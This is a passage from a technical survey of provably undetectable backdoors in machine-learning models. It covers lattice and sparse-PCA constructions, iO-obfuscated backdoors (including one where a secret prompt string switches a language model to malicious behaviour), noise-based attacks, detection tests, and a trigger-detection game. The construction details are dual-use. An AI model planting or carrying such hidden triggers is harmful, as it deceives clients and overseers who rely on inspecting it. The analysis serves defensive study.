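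More elaborate averages fail as well. A statistical-query method learns about a distribution only through the averages of functions that it chooses, up to some error. These include means, variances and higher moments. The average of $\cos(2\pi\langle g,s\rangle)$ would reveal the backdoor, because it is close to −1 for the backdoored weights and close to 0 for honest ones. But a method that doesn't know s has to guess it. With a wrong guess s′, both averages are close to 0 unless s′ lies within a fraction of a unit of s or one of its whole-number multiples, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with k.

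Bruna and colleagues prove that every statistical-query method needs more than polynomially many queries to recognise the pancakes, even if each query returns an extremely precise average. When L is of order $\sqrt k$ or more, the number of queries is exponential. The bound needs no cryptographic assumption, so it is independent evidence that the pancakes are hard to recognise.

The bound doesn't cover every algorithm, however. If the inner products are exact half-integers, with no noise, an efficient method based on LLL, a classical algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the key. This method uses the arithmetic of individual vectors instead of averages. The trainer must therefore add enough noise to defeat LLL but not so much that the features stop flipping. Noise at a small inverse power of d meets both conditions, and if lattice problems are hard, no other efficient method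 works at that level either.

### A backdoor in random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same template to a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest procedure draws Gaussian vectors $g_i$ and sets a threshold τ from the data. The network outputs +1 if the average of the units' outputs exceeds τ.

The malicious trainer picks a secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, and draws the weight vectors from

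$$\mathcal N(0,\;I_d+\theta\,\nu\nu^{T}),$$

a Gaussian whose variance is 1 in every direction except ν, where it is 1 + θ. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λν to the input, with λ larger than 1/θ. This works in one direction only, from −1 to +1.

For an input x of length 1 perpendicular to ν, the inner products $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ have variance 1 before the shift and $1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)$ after it. A ReLU unit whose inner product has standard deviation σ outputs $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ on average, so with θ = 1 and λ = 2 the average output rises from 0.40 to 1.20.

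Much of this rise occurs because longer inputs produce larger outputs, even without a backdoor. In an honest network, adding a vector of length 2 in any direction perpendicular to the input raises the average to 0.89. A client could remove this effect by scaling every input back to length 1, but the backdoored input would still give 0.54, well above the 0.40 that ordinary inputs give. In a wide network of this kind, all ordinary inputs of length 1 score close to 0.40, so a useful threshold has to lie near that value and the backdoor still works. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction and offer it as evidence that the template is flexible.

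Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA problem. For m of order d, a constant θ and a key with k up to about $\sqrt d$ entries, the 2022 paper treats the problem as hard under the planted clique conjecture. But two simple tests suggest that this claim is too broad.

The first test adds up the squares of all the weights. In an honest network the total is about md, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2md}$, and the backdoor adds about θm. With m = d and θ = 1, the shift is 0.7 standard deviations, which gives the test an advantage of roughly 0.28. The test is unreliable, but its advantage is far from negligible, so the construction does not meet the strict definition of undetectability at these settings.

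The other test checks one coordinate at a time. Each of the key's k entries adds about θ/k to the variance of its coordinate, while the measured variance fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/m}$. Suppose m and d are both a million and θ is 1. A key with 32 entries raises the variance in its coordinates by 0.031, which is 22 times the fluctuation, so a detector would find it. With 1,000 entries the rise is 0.001, below the fluctuation of 0.0014. The key therefore needs about $\sqrt d$ entries, the upper end of the range that the paper allows, unless θ is much smaller. A smaller θ requires a larger shift of the input.

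Finding a detector would also have different consequences for the two constructions. A detector for the lattice construction would solve the underlying lattice problems in the worst case. Nobody has shown anything similar for planted clique, where the conjecture is about random graphs. A fast algorithm for planted clique would be surprising, but most of cryptography would remain secure.

### What the proofs take for granted

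Both constructions need the trainer to choose the random numbers. Cryptographic proofs can show that the trainer ran the right procedure on the right data, but they don't help if the trainer chose the randomness, because the backdoored network is the output of that procedure. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) suggests the natural remedy of having an honest party supply the randomness.

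The constructions also need the first layer's weights to stay as the trainer drew them. In the image example with c = 2, the weight vectors have a length of about 388. Moving one by 0.0063 along the direction of the key changes its inner product with the key by 0.25. The shift then turns the cosine by a quarter or three quarters of a full turn, and the new value has no fixed relation to the old one. An ordinary training step spreads its changes over many directions, so only a small part of each would fall along the key, but the proof does not limit the total. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent, though later work has planted sparse PCA keys in pre-trained networks.

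Finally, the proofs rely on knowing the honest distribution of the weights exactly. The attacker needs a second distribution that contains a secret and is provably hard to tell from the first. Such a distribution exists for the standard Gaussian. But nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so there is no precise target for the second distribution to match. Vafa and colleagues accordingly describe white-box undetectable backdoors as known only for "a limited class of models".

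The proofs apply only to detectors with limited computing power. Later work also found that the key gives its holder less power over other people than you would expect from the construction.

### One trigger reveals the key

The activation step adds the same vector s to every input. Anyone who has a backdoored input and the original can subtract the original to get s, then add s to any input they like. Snoogle's customers could therefore resell the service, as with the fixed password. The ReLU version has the same weakness, because the difference between the two inputs is λν.

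The bank might learn the key without any customer deliberately revealing it, because an applicant who reapplies with an altered form after a refusal gives the bank both versions. The bank can then compute the inner product of their difference with every weight vector. In an honest network, the inner product of a weight vector with a long vector chosen without regard to the weights falls within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time. The chance that this happens by coincidence for all 1,000 units of a network is about $10^{-1699}$.

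A single leaked pair would thus expose the backdoor and allow anyone to use it. The signature backdoor, by contrast, is visible in the weights but non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

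## What changes if the detector has unlimited computing power?

With unlimited computing power, a detector can find the key of the CLWE backdoor by trying every possible key. In the image example, the key changes 388 of the 150,528 input values. For every choice of 388 positions, the detector lays a fine grid over the values the key could have there. Fewer than $10^{2600}$ grid points are enough to put one within 0.02 units of the true key. The detector computes each point's inner product with every weight vector and checks whether all the results lie within 0.1 of a half-integer.

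In a backdoored network, the grid point next to the key passes this check. In an honest network, a given point passes for one weight vector about 20% of the time, and for all m vectors with probability $0.2^m$. About 4,000 units are enough to make a false alarm very unlikely. The honest procedure uses at least as many units as the input has values, and at that width the chance that any grid point passes is below $10^{-100000}$. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that polynomially many weight vectors contain enough information to identify the pattern, so their theorem relies on the search taking too long. A similar search finds the key of the ReLU network.

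Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE backdoor with the standard Python libraries numpy and scipy. When they plotted the weights along the secret direction, the evenly spaced bands were clearly visible. Their statistical tests, which neither used the direction nor searched for it, found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models in either the weights or the outputs. These results therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to find the direction.

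The search succeeds because an honest network of that width contains no vector that behaves like the key. A backdoor can stay hidden from a detector with unlimited computing power only if honest networks already contain many such vectors, so that one more doesn't stand out. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) achieve this with a first layer much narrower than the input.

### Three constraints on the network

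From here on, n is the number of input values and m is the number of units in the first layer. The network computes g(Ax), where A is the matrix of first-layer weights and g is everything after it. It has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a frozen Gaussian matrix with m much smaller than n. Training never changes it.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz: for some positive numbers α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always at least α and at most β times the distance between u and v.
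- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint has a precedent in ordinary machine learning, which uses random matrices of this kind to reduce the number of values per input while roughly preserving the distances between inputs.

The second constraint is more restrictive. The theorem holds for networks that use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to 0, and whose weight matrices after the first layer never shrink any direction much more than another. A later layer can't be narrower than the one before it, because a narrower layer would map some distant points to the same place. This excludes the usual classifier, which narrows to one output per class. The theorem therefore suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers that other programs compare.

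Without the third constraint, inputs could be any real numbers and the trainer would have no special power, because anyone could solve the m equations Az = 0 in n unknowns and add the solution z to an input without changing the output. When the entries of z must be small whole numbers, finding z becomes a lattice problem.

### The planted vector

The backdoor key is a vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1, chosen at random. The trainer picks z first and then draws the weights so that every entry of Az is tiny. To activate the backdoor on an input x, the trainer adds z to it. Then

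$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive almost the same values and produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs δ-colliding if their outputs are at most δ apart.

To draw a row of A, the trainer picks a number b from a Gaussian distribution with variance n, restricted to the range from $-\kappa\sqrt n$ to $\kappa\sqrt n$, where κ is very small. The trainer then draws an ordinary Gaussian vector a and corrects it:

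$$a' = a+\frac{b-\langle a,z\rangle}{n}\,z.$$

The inner product of a′ with z is exactly b. With n = 10,000, the correction moves each weight by about 0.01, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

### Why an unlimited search finds nothing

A vector of +1s and −1s is a solution for a matrix A if every entry of its product with A is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value. An honest matrix has an average of $2^n\phi^m$ solutions, where φ ≈ 0.8κ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −κ and κ. With m = 100, n = 10,000 and κ = $2^{-99}$, the average is about $10^{20}$. A detector that searched all $2^{10000}$ sign vectors would therefore find many solutions in an honest matrix too, and nothing distinguishes the planted solution from the others.

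The planted matrices still don't have exactly the honest distribution. A matrix with twice as many solutions is compatible with twice as many keys, so the trainer is twice as likely to produce it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the probability density of a backdoored matrix A is, up to a constant, the Gaussian density multiplied by N(A), the number of solutions. The best possible test is therefore to count the solutions and check whether there are more than average.

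This test gains little because N(A) hardly varies from one honest matrix to another. To show this, the proof compares the average of N(A)² with the square of the average of N(A). The average of N(A)² depends on how often two sign vectors are both solutions. If the vectors are perpendicular, whether one is a solution is independent of whether the other is. If they overlap by a fraction ρ of their length, the probability that both are solutions rises by a factor of at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$. For two random sign vectors, ρ is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the factor is typically about $1 + m/(2n)$. In the example this is 1.005, so N(A) varies by about 7%.

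The number of solutions varies between instances because the layer gives similar inputs similar outputs, which is also what makes it useful for machine learning. Comparable cryptographic functions use modular arithmetic, which removes most of this link between input and output similarity, and in some of them every instance has the same number of solutions. Most of the variation comes from pairs of inputs that are almost perpendicular. Each of these pairs contributes very little, but they vastly outnumber the others.

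### What the theorem guarantees

The measure of closeness is total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any detector can have, however much it computes. Theorem 7 of Bogdanov and colleagues states that a trainer can modify any efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints so that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\text{distance}\approx\sqrt{m/n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{strength}\ge\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\beta_{\text{upper}}}.$$

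The distance is between complete descriptions of the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights. The Lipschitz factor $\beta_{\text{upper}}$ is the ratio β/α for the later layers.

Backdoor strength measures how much better someone with the key can do than someone without it. Suppose the key holder can bring the outputs within a distance $\delta_0$ for every input, while no efficient algorithm without the key can bring the outputs of even one pair of inputs within a distance $\delta_1$. The strength is then $\delta_1/\delta_0$, and the key gives a provable advantage only if this ratio exceeds 1.

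For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the distance is about 0.1. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models would therefore flag at most about 11% of backdoored ones. The strength is $2^{100}/1000$ (about $10^{27}$) divided by the Lipschitz factor.

That factor can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. A common slope for leaky ReLUs is 0.01, so each layer can multiply the factor by 100. With perfectly conditioned weight matrices, the guaranteed strength falls to about $10^7$ at ten layers and below 1 at 14. These are worst-case bounds, and the true advantage may be larger.

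A strength of $10^{27}$ also needs weights with far more digits than usual, which the proof allows. Rounding the weights to ordinary 32-bit precision would add about $10^{-6}$ to each entry of Az, which should be around $10^{-28}$. Randomly changing every weight by 0.01 would add about 1 to each entry and remove the trainer's provable advantage, so the first layer has to stay frozen.

### Where lattice problems come in

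The bound on the distance holds without any unproven assumption. Only the claim that other people can't find collisions needs a cryptographic assumption, and Bogdanov and colleagues use the hardness of LWE.

In the example, the largest entry of Az is a few hundred if z is a random sign vector. The best known efficient algorithm can bring it down to the order of 10. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get it much below 1, even if the entries of z can be whole numbers larger than ±1. The planted vector makes it about $10^{-28}$.

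Finding a collision in the whole network is no easier than finding one in the first layer. If two inputs have nearly equal outputs, their first-layer values must also be close, because the later layers can't shrink distances by more than a factor of α. The difference between the two inputs is then a vector of whole numbers that A maps close to zero, which is what the lattice assumption rules out.

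The assumption concerns honest matrices, though, and the outsider has a backdoored one. A distance of 0.1 is too large to bridge this gap, since an attack that works on 5% of backdoored models might never work on honest ones. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure called Rényi divergence. If an attack succeeds on backdoored models with probability p, it succeeds on honest ones with probability at least

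$$p^2 e^{-D},$$

where D is the divergence, about 0.005 in the example. An attack that worked on backdoored models with more than negligible probability would also work on honest ones, and so would solve the lattice problem.

Breaking LWE would let detectors find the white-box CLWE backdoor. In the white-box construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, it could let everyone find collisions, which would remove the trainer's advantage but would not make it easier to tell whether the trainer had planted a backdoor.

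### How much a detector can still learn

The distance of $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks as the input grows but isn't negligible, so this backdoor doesn't meet the strict 2022 definition. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test achieves nearly the largest possible advantage. Like the test against the ReLU backdoor, it adds up the squares of the first-layer weights. Planting removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the expected total by about 1 per row. In the example, the honest total averages 1,000,000 and fluctuates by about 1,400, while the backdoored total averages about 100 less, so the test's advantage is about 0.03.

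This is useless for judging one model, but evidence may build up over many models from the same trainer. Bogdanov and colleagues analyse a single model, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their test. If the trainer backdoors every model with a new key, the total shortfall over 100 models is 10,000 and the fluctuation is about 14,000, which gives an advantage of roughly 0.28. A client or regulator who pooled 1,800 models would reach the right verdict about 93% of the time.

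Reusing a key is much riskier for the trainer. Two independent honest matrices of this size almost certainly have no solution in common, because the expected number of shared solutions is below $10^{-2900}$. A detector with unlimited computing power that sees two models with the same key can therefore be practically certain that they are backdoored.

### The strength of the 2022 backdoor

The 2022 definition doesn't require that the key let its holder do anything other people can't. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the CLWE backdoor has a strength below one, and that anyone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

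The honest network probably treats even inputs one unit apart as unrelated, so about half of all one-unit changes to a single value should flip the answer. Anyone who can query the model can therefore try one-unit changes to one value after another until the answer flips. In the image example, the backdoor key has to change 388 values to flip the answer, but its change works on nearly every input without any queries.

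The finding doesn't affect the undetectability theorem, but it weakens the threat the theorem describes. A customer would have little reason to pay Snoogle for a large change to an application when a few queries would reveal a much smaller one that works. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem if the honest classifier is robust.

### Collisions and flipped labels

The statistical result concerns collisions, in which two distant inputs produce nearly the same output. The harm in the bank example comes from the 2022 backdoors, which make two nearby inputs produce different answers. Snoogle couldn't use a collision to turn a refusal into an approval.

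Vafa and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor in terms of collisions, meaning that the trainer can turn any input x into a distant x′ with the same answer. This is trivial for a classifier with two answers, since any distant input that gets the same answer would do. The definition becomes meaningful when the output is a list of numbers and other people can't find distant inputs whose outputs are as close as the trainer's.

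Collisions matter where a program compares outputs to decide whether two inputs are alike, as when a service matches uploaded images against a list. The trainer could heavily distort an image on the list by adding a multiple of z, such as 50z, and it would still match because the output would barely change. Adding z alone would change each pixel by only 1, which is invisible, and the outputs ought to agree for such similar images anyway. The trainer can't choose what the distorted image looks like, because z has to be random.

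### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the first layer reduced to 256 values. A linear classifier that used the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Compressing the range of pixel values to leave room for a visible multiple of z lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The outputs for an original picture and its backdoored version could be orders of magnitude closer than the outputs for two pictures of the same category.

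The experiment shows that such networks can learn something useful, but the theorem gives no guarantee at this size. The formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before dividing by the Lipschitz factor. The sum-of-squares test should have an advantage of about 0.16.

A second experiment compared the planted vector with the best vectors that several algorithms found for a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 units. With 30 units, the normalised length of $Az$ was $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ for the planted vector and 0.13 for the best vector from three algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly $10^9$, though the ratios in their results are closer to $2$–$4\cdot10^8$. A standard normality test did not detect anything unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix.

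Bogdanov and colleagues point out that these planted values are far smaller than the theorem allows. With 10 units, the expected number of equally good solutions in an honest matrix is below $10^{-50}$, so a detector that tried all $2^{100}$ sign vectors would expose the backdoor. The lattice algorithm LLL also finds the planted vector if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 3.3 times as many inputs as units, LLL failed as long as κ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that efficient detectors still fail when κ is this small, but they have not proved it.

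### The same key as proof of ownership

An honest trainer could use the same construction to prove that they trained a model. The trainer keeps z secret until a dispute, then reveals it to a verifier, who runs the model on the all-zero vector and on z and accepts the claim if the outputs are close enough. An honestly trained model also has such vectors, but nobody can find one efficiently if LWE is hard, so someone who can present one almost certainly planted it. This proof doesn't require adding a circuit to the model, as a signature checker would, and the verifier doesn't need to see the weights.

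The proof works only once, because anyone who has seen z can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would convince a verifier that the trainer knows such a vector without revealing it. They expect these to be practical because the check consists of running the model on two inputs. Even a zero-knowledge proof would identify only whoever drew the first layer, who need not have trained the rest. A thief could also make the proof fail by adding a little noise to the first-layer weights.

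## Do the proofs cover networks trained in the ordinary way?

The white-box backdoors described so far are hidden in weights that the trainer draws at random and never changes. Deep networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight many times in response to the data. Whether a proof can cover networks trained this way depends on when the attacker acts.

If the attacker hides a key in the random starting weights and then runs the client's own training procedure on them, the key stays hidden. Training is efficient, so anyone with a detector for the finished network could also detect the tampered starting weights by training a network from them and running the detector on it. But the backdoor may stop working, because even small changes to the weights can spoil the features it relies on.

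An attacker could instead edit the weights after training. This makes a working backdoor easier to get, but proving it undetectable requires showing that edited weights look like honestly trained ones, whose distribution nobody can write down. Anyone can sample from that distribution by training networks, but there is no known hard problem whose harmless instances look like trained weights.

Two papers avoid this by redefining the honest model. One adds obfuscation at the end of training, and the other adds random noise.

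### Obfuscating the finished network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* allows any training method, provided that the trainer obfuscates the result before releasing it. The honest trainer does the following:

1. Train a network f as usual.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C, a network of logic gates, rounding each input to a fixed number of binary digits.
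3. Obfuscate C with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

The malicious trainer alters the circuit just before step 3. Simply adding a signature checker there and hiding it with iO would not give white-box undetectability, as Goldwasser and colleagues remarked in 2022. Valid signatures exist for every verification key, so a circuit with a checker always behaves differently from C on some inputs, and the guarantee of iO doesn't apply.

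The solution is to add a second lock that may or may not have a key. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The altered circuit contains a verification key vk and a string r of 2λ bits. It reads the low-order digits of the input as a possible seed s and signature σ, and the other digits as a message w:

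$$\tilde C(w,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\hat C(w) & \text{if } G(s)=r \text{ and Verify}(vk,w,\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ C(w,s,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ĉ is whatever behaviour the attacker wants, such as always approving the application. The attacker picks a secret seed s\* and sets r = G(s\*).

The proof compares this circuit with a version in which r is truly random. There are only $2^\lambda$ seeds but $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the probability that some seed produces r is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. If none does, no input can pass the check, and this version behaves exactly like C. iO then guarantees that no efficient detector can distinguish its obfuscation from that of the honest circuit.

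The dud and the real backdoor differ only in whether r is random or comes from the generator. Anyone given a string r of unknown origin could build the circuit around it, obfuscate it and run a backdoor detector on the result. A detector that could tell the two apart would therefore break the generator. Adding the two steps together gives

$$\left|\Pr[A(iO(C))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(\tilde C))=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda_{iO})+\mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

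where negl stands for a negligible quantity and $\lambda_{iO}$ is the security parameter of the obfuscation.

The generator can serve as the lock because it is hard to break on average. A logical formula that has a solution in the malicious version and none in the honest one would not work in its place. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is hard in the worst case, but this doesn't protect any particular formula, since some detector will have its solution built in.

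### What the theorem gives

The theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient iO exist. It covers any network f with inputs and output between 0 and 1 whose output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. For every target output c and every tolerance ε > 0, a malicious trainer can produce a network f′ with these properties:

- No efficient detector that reads all the weights can tell f′ from the honestly obfuscated version of f.
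- The backdoor is non-replicable.
- The key holder can turn any input x into an x′ with $\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ and $|f'(x')-c|\le\varepsilon$.

Distance here means the largest change in any single input value. The trainer's running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit and the security parameters, and grows only with the logarithms of L and 1/ε.

This backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues did not achieve. Obfuscation is needed only to hide the backdoor. The circuit contains the verification key but not the secret signing key, so even someone who read the plain circuit could not forge new triggers. The paper states instead that obfuscation is also essential for non-replicability, because an inspector could otherwise read the signing key.

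The pipeline also needs a step that the paper doesn't list. The honest trainer has to pad C with idle gates until it is as large as the backdoored circuit would be, because iO hides differences only between circuits of the same size. Without the padding, a detector could spot the backdoor from the network's size.

The padding matters more in the version for language models, where the circuit contains two complete models, an honest one and a malicious one that takes over when a secret string appears in the prompt. An honest trainer would have to release a model padded to roughly twice its normal size.

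The language-model theorem is also weaker because it does not guarantee non-replicability, and because its formal definition of hiding a string in a prompt requires only that the model can recover the string. The altered prompt need not keep its meaning or look normal.

### An honest model that nobody trains

The theorem compares one obfuscated network with another, a baseline that Bogdanov and colleagues consider contrived. A client who ordered an ordinary image classifier would see at once that they had received thousands of simulated logic gates instead, with or without a backdoor. The theorem gives no reason to think that an attacker could hide the same backdoor in the ordinary classifier.

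*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* defends obfuscation on the grounds that honest companies have good reasons to use it. Weights can reveal trade secrets and training data, and software companies already ship compiled code instead of source code, as Microsoft does with Office. If obfuscation worked well, a company could let customers run its model on their own machines without showing them how it works.

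This is a reasonable motive, but it requires more than iO provides. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its answers, which iO doesn't guarantee. The paper also describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

Still, the theorem is a useful warning about any future market in obfuscated models. A client who accepts an obfuscated model loses most of the benefit of reading the weights, so the black-box results from 2022 already describe that client's situation fairly well. A rule against obfuscated models would restore this benefit.

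### Adding noise to a trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from a trained image classifier and changes only its last, fully connected layers. The attack adds Gaussian noise to some of the weights, with extra variance along a secret direction that has few nonzero entries. The reference model is the same classifier with noise that lacks this extra variance. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 paper used for random ReLU networks. The original weights cancel out because they are the same in both models.

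The argument for counting the reference model as clean is that it behaves like a clean model. If the noise is small compared with the classifier's margin, meaning the gap between its highest score and the next, the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it. No efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from the reference, so an efficient detector must flag both about equally often.

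The margin assumption covers nearly all ordinary inputs but not triggered ones, so it doesn't strictly rule out the noise creating a new trigger. The experiments help fill this gap. The noisy and original classifiers gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the network and dataset, and the attacker's trigger worked about equally often on both.

A more serious problem is that a client doesn't have to be a "sound detector" in this sense. A client could refuse every model with unexplained noise in its weights, and if honest trainers never add such noise, this policy would reject no honestly trained model. The policy would be easy to apply if the attacker had started from a public model, because subtracting the public weights would expose the noise. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the policy rejects the reference model too. So Bogdanov and colleagues' objection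 to obfuscated baselines also applies here, though in a milder form, because a slightly noisy classifier is much closer to an ordinary one than an obfuscated classifier is.

The guarantee is also weaker than the 2022 definition requires, because it has the same limits as the planted clique conjecture. A detector's advantage must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate.

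The extension to several layers is doubtful too. The columns of weights that the attack changes in one layer include all those that feed the secret direction in the next. A detector that knows the original weights can identify the changed columns and restrict its search to a small block of the next layer. If the attack changes equally many columns in both layers and doubles the variance of the noise along the secret direction, the same calculation as for the random ReLU network shows that summing the squares of the noise in that block gives an advantage of about 0.28, however wide the layers are. According to the paper's proof sketch, recovering the attacker's hidden coefficients is as hard as sparse PCA, but this test doesn't need to recover them.

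### What the experiments measured

The experiments used a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each result is an average over ten runs.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases. It was less reliable on traffic signs, where averages ranged from 60.8% to 75% and results varied widely between runs. On house numbers, the trigger worked 75.5% of the time on the backdoored convolutional network but also 28.6% of the time on the clean one, so part of its success did not come from the backdoor.

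The paper ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on the backdoored models and the clean reference models. All three try to reconstruct a trigger and then test whether it is suspicious. Their average advantage was 0.12, which is close to guessing. With only ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16. Neural Cleanse flagged 33% of the backdoored models and 34% of the clean ones. FeatureRE nearly always gave both kinds the same verdict. UNICORN did a little better with the nine settings pooled, flagging 28 of 90 backdoored models and 15 of 90 clean ones.

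Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test and does better than all of them. The defender can do this because the threat model gives it access to fresh data. On house numbers, reference versions of ResNet-18 scored 94.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. The backdoored versions averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rule that flags any model below 93% would have an advantage of about 0.9. The same approach would work for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 86.8% to 78.3%.

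The vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on any dataset, and only 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so accuracy is a much weaker signal for that model. But the ResNet-18 results show that the theorem's guarantee did not yet hold at the sizes tested. A model is detectable if an efficient detector can flag it by its accuracy, even if three well-known detectors miss it.

Other practical attacks on trained networks are not claimed to be undetectable in general. The signature checkers that Ngo and colleagues attached to image classifiers in 2025 are hidden only from people who query the model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 attack on modern classifiers, supported by evidence that it survives several defences but not by a proof. They also describe a 2023 attack that edits the last layer of a face-recognition network so that a chosen person no longer matches their own photos. Its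 inventors found that some simple matrix statistics could reveal the edit, and then found ways around those tests. Such an attack may still be detectable by tests its inventors did not consider, whereas a proof of undetectability covers every efficient test, as long as its assumptions hold.

### From asymptotic theorems to networks of a given size

Even a correct proof with a natural baseline would not directly apply to a client's network, because the theorems are asymptotic and that network has a fixed size.

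Cryptographers have studied the best attacks on standard signature schemes in detail and choose key sizes that make forgery infeasible, so the difficulty of forging a trigger for the signature backdoor can be estimated numerically. The bound for the checksum backdoor, $q\cdot2^{-n}$, is also exact. The white-box proofs based on lattices and sparse PCA show how the difficulty of detecting a backdoor scales, but they don't give a figure for any particular network.

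Size matters a lot for sparse PCA because its hardness is based on the planted clique conjecture, which covers only cliques of between about 2 log₂ n and √n points in a graph of n points. With a million points, the range is 40 to 1,000. With 512 points, the number of values that a standard ResNet-18 passes to its final layer, it is only 18 to about 23. The reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA doesn't preserve sizes exactly, but the conjecture gives an attacker little reason to expect that a backdoor in a layer this small would be undetectable.

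Collins and colleagues had the same problem when they implemented the 2022 random-feature construction. The theorem specifies the noise and the tolerated error only as powers of the key's length, so they had to search for actual values. In that search, they checked that the inner products would land close enough to half-integers for the features to flip, but they didn't estimate how long a lattice attack would take at those values. They also didn't try to reproduce the lattice reduction.

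A backdoor can pass standard statistical tests and still be insecure, since even a key far too short to resist a lattice attack would pass a variance test. Estimating how well a backdoor of a given size is hidden would require running the best lattice algorithms against it, as Bogdanov and colleagues did on a small scale with LLL.

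## Can a defender recognise the trigger when it is used?

A defender who looks for triggers at runtime can examine the input that has just arrived, which the detectors in the earlier theorems could not. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defined a game that measures how much this helps.

### The game

Inputs are strings of n bits, and every function in the game answers 0 or 1. Both players know a class $\mathcal F$ of functions, for example every network with a given architecture. The game has four moves:

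1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws an input $x^*$ from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to accept or reject without knowing which it is.

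The backdoored function has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. If $f^*$ breaks either condition, the defender wins whenever the coin selects $f^*$. Random guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

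In the bank example, f is an honest classifier and $x^*$ is one customer's application. The attacker replaces f with a classifier that gives this customer the opposite answer and changes at most a fraction ε of all answers.

The attacker chooses the original function, so the game has no honest training algorithm. The 2022 definition required the trigger to be close to some other input, but this game instead requires the two functions to be close to each other. Christiano and colleagues also give a version for functions that output numbers, in which the functions' average squared difference is at most ε and their outputs on the trigger differ by at least 1.

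### Why chance has to draw the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for two functions that agree almost everywhere, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then be unable to tell which function was the original. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very simple class of functions.

The indicator function $1_a$ equals 1 on the string $a$ and 0 on every other string. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all $2^n$ indicator functions and let $D$ be uniform. The VC dimension of $\mathcal F$, the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way, is 1. This is because $\mathcal F$ can label any single input 0 or 1, but no indicator function equals 1 on two inputs.

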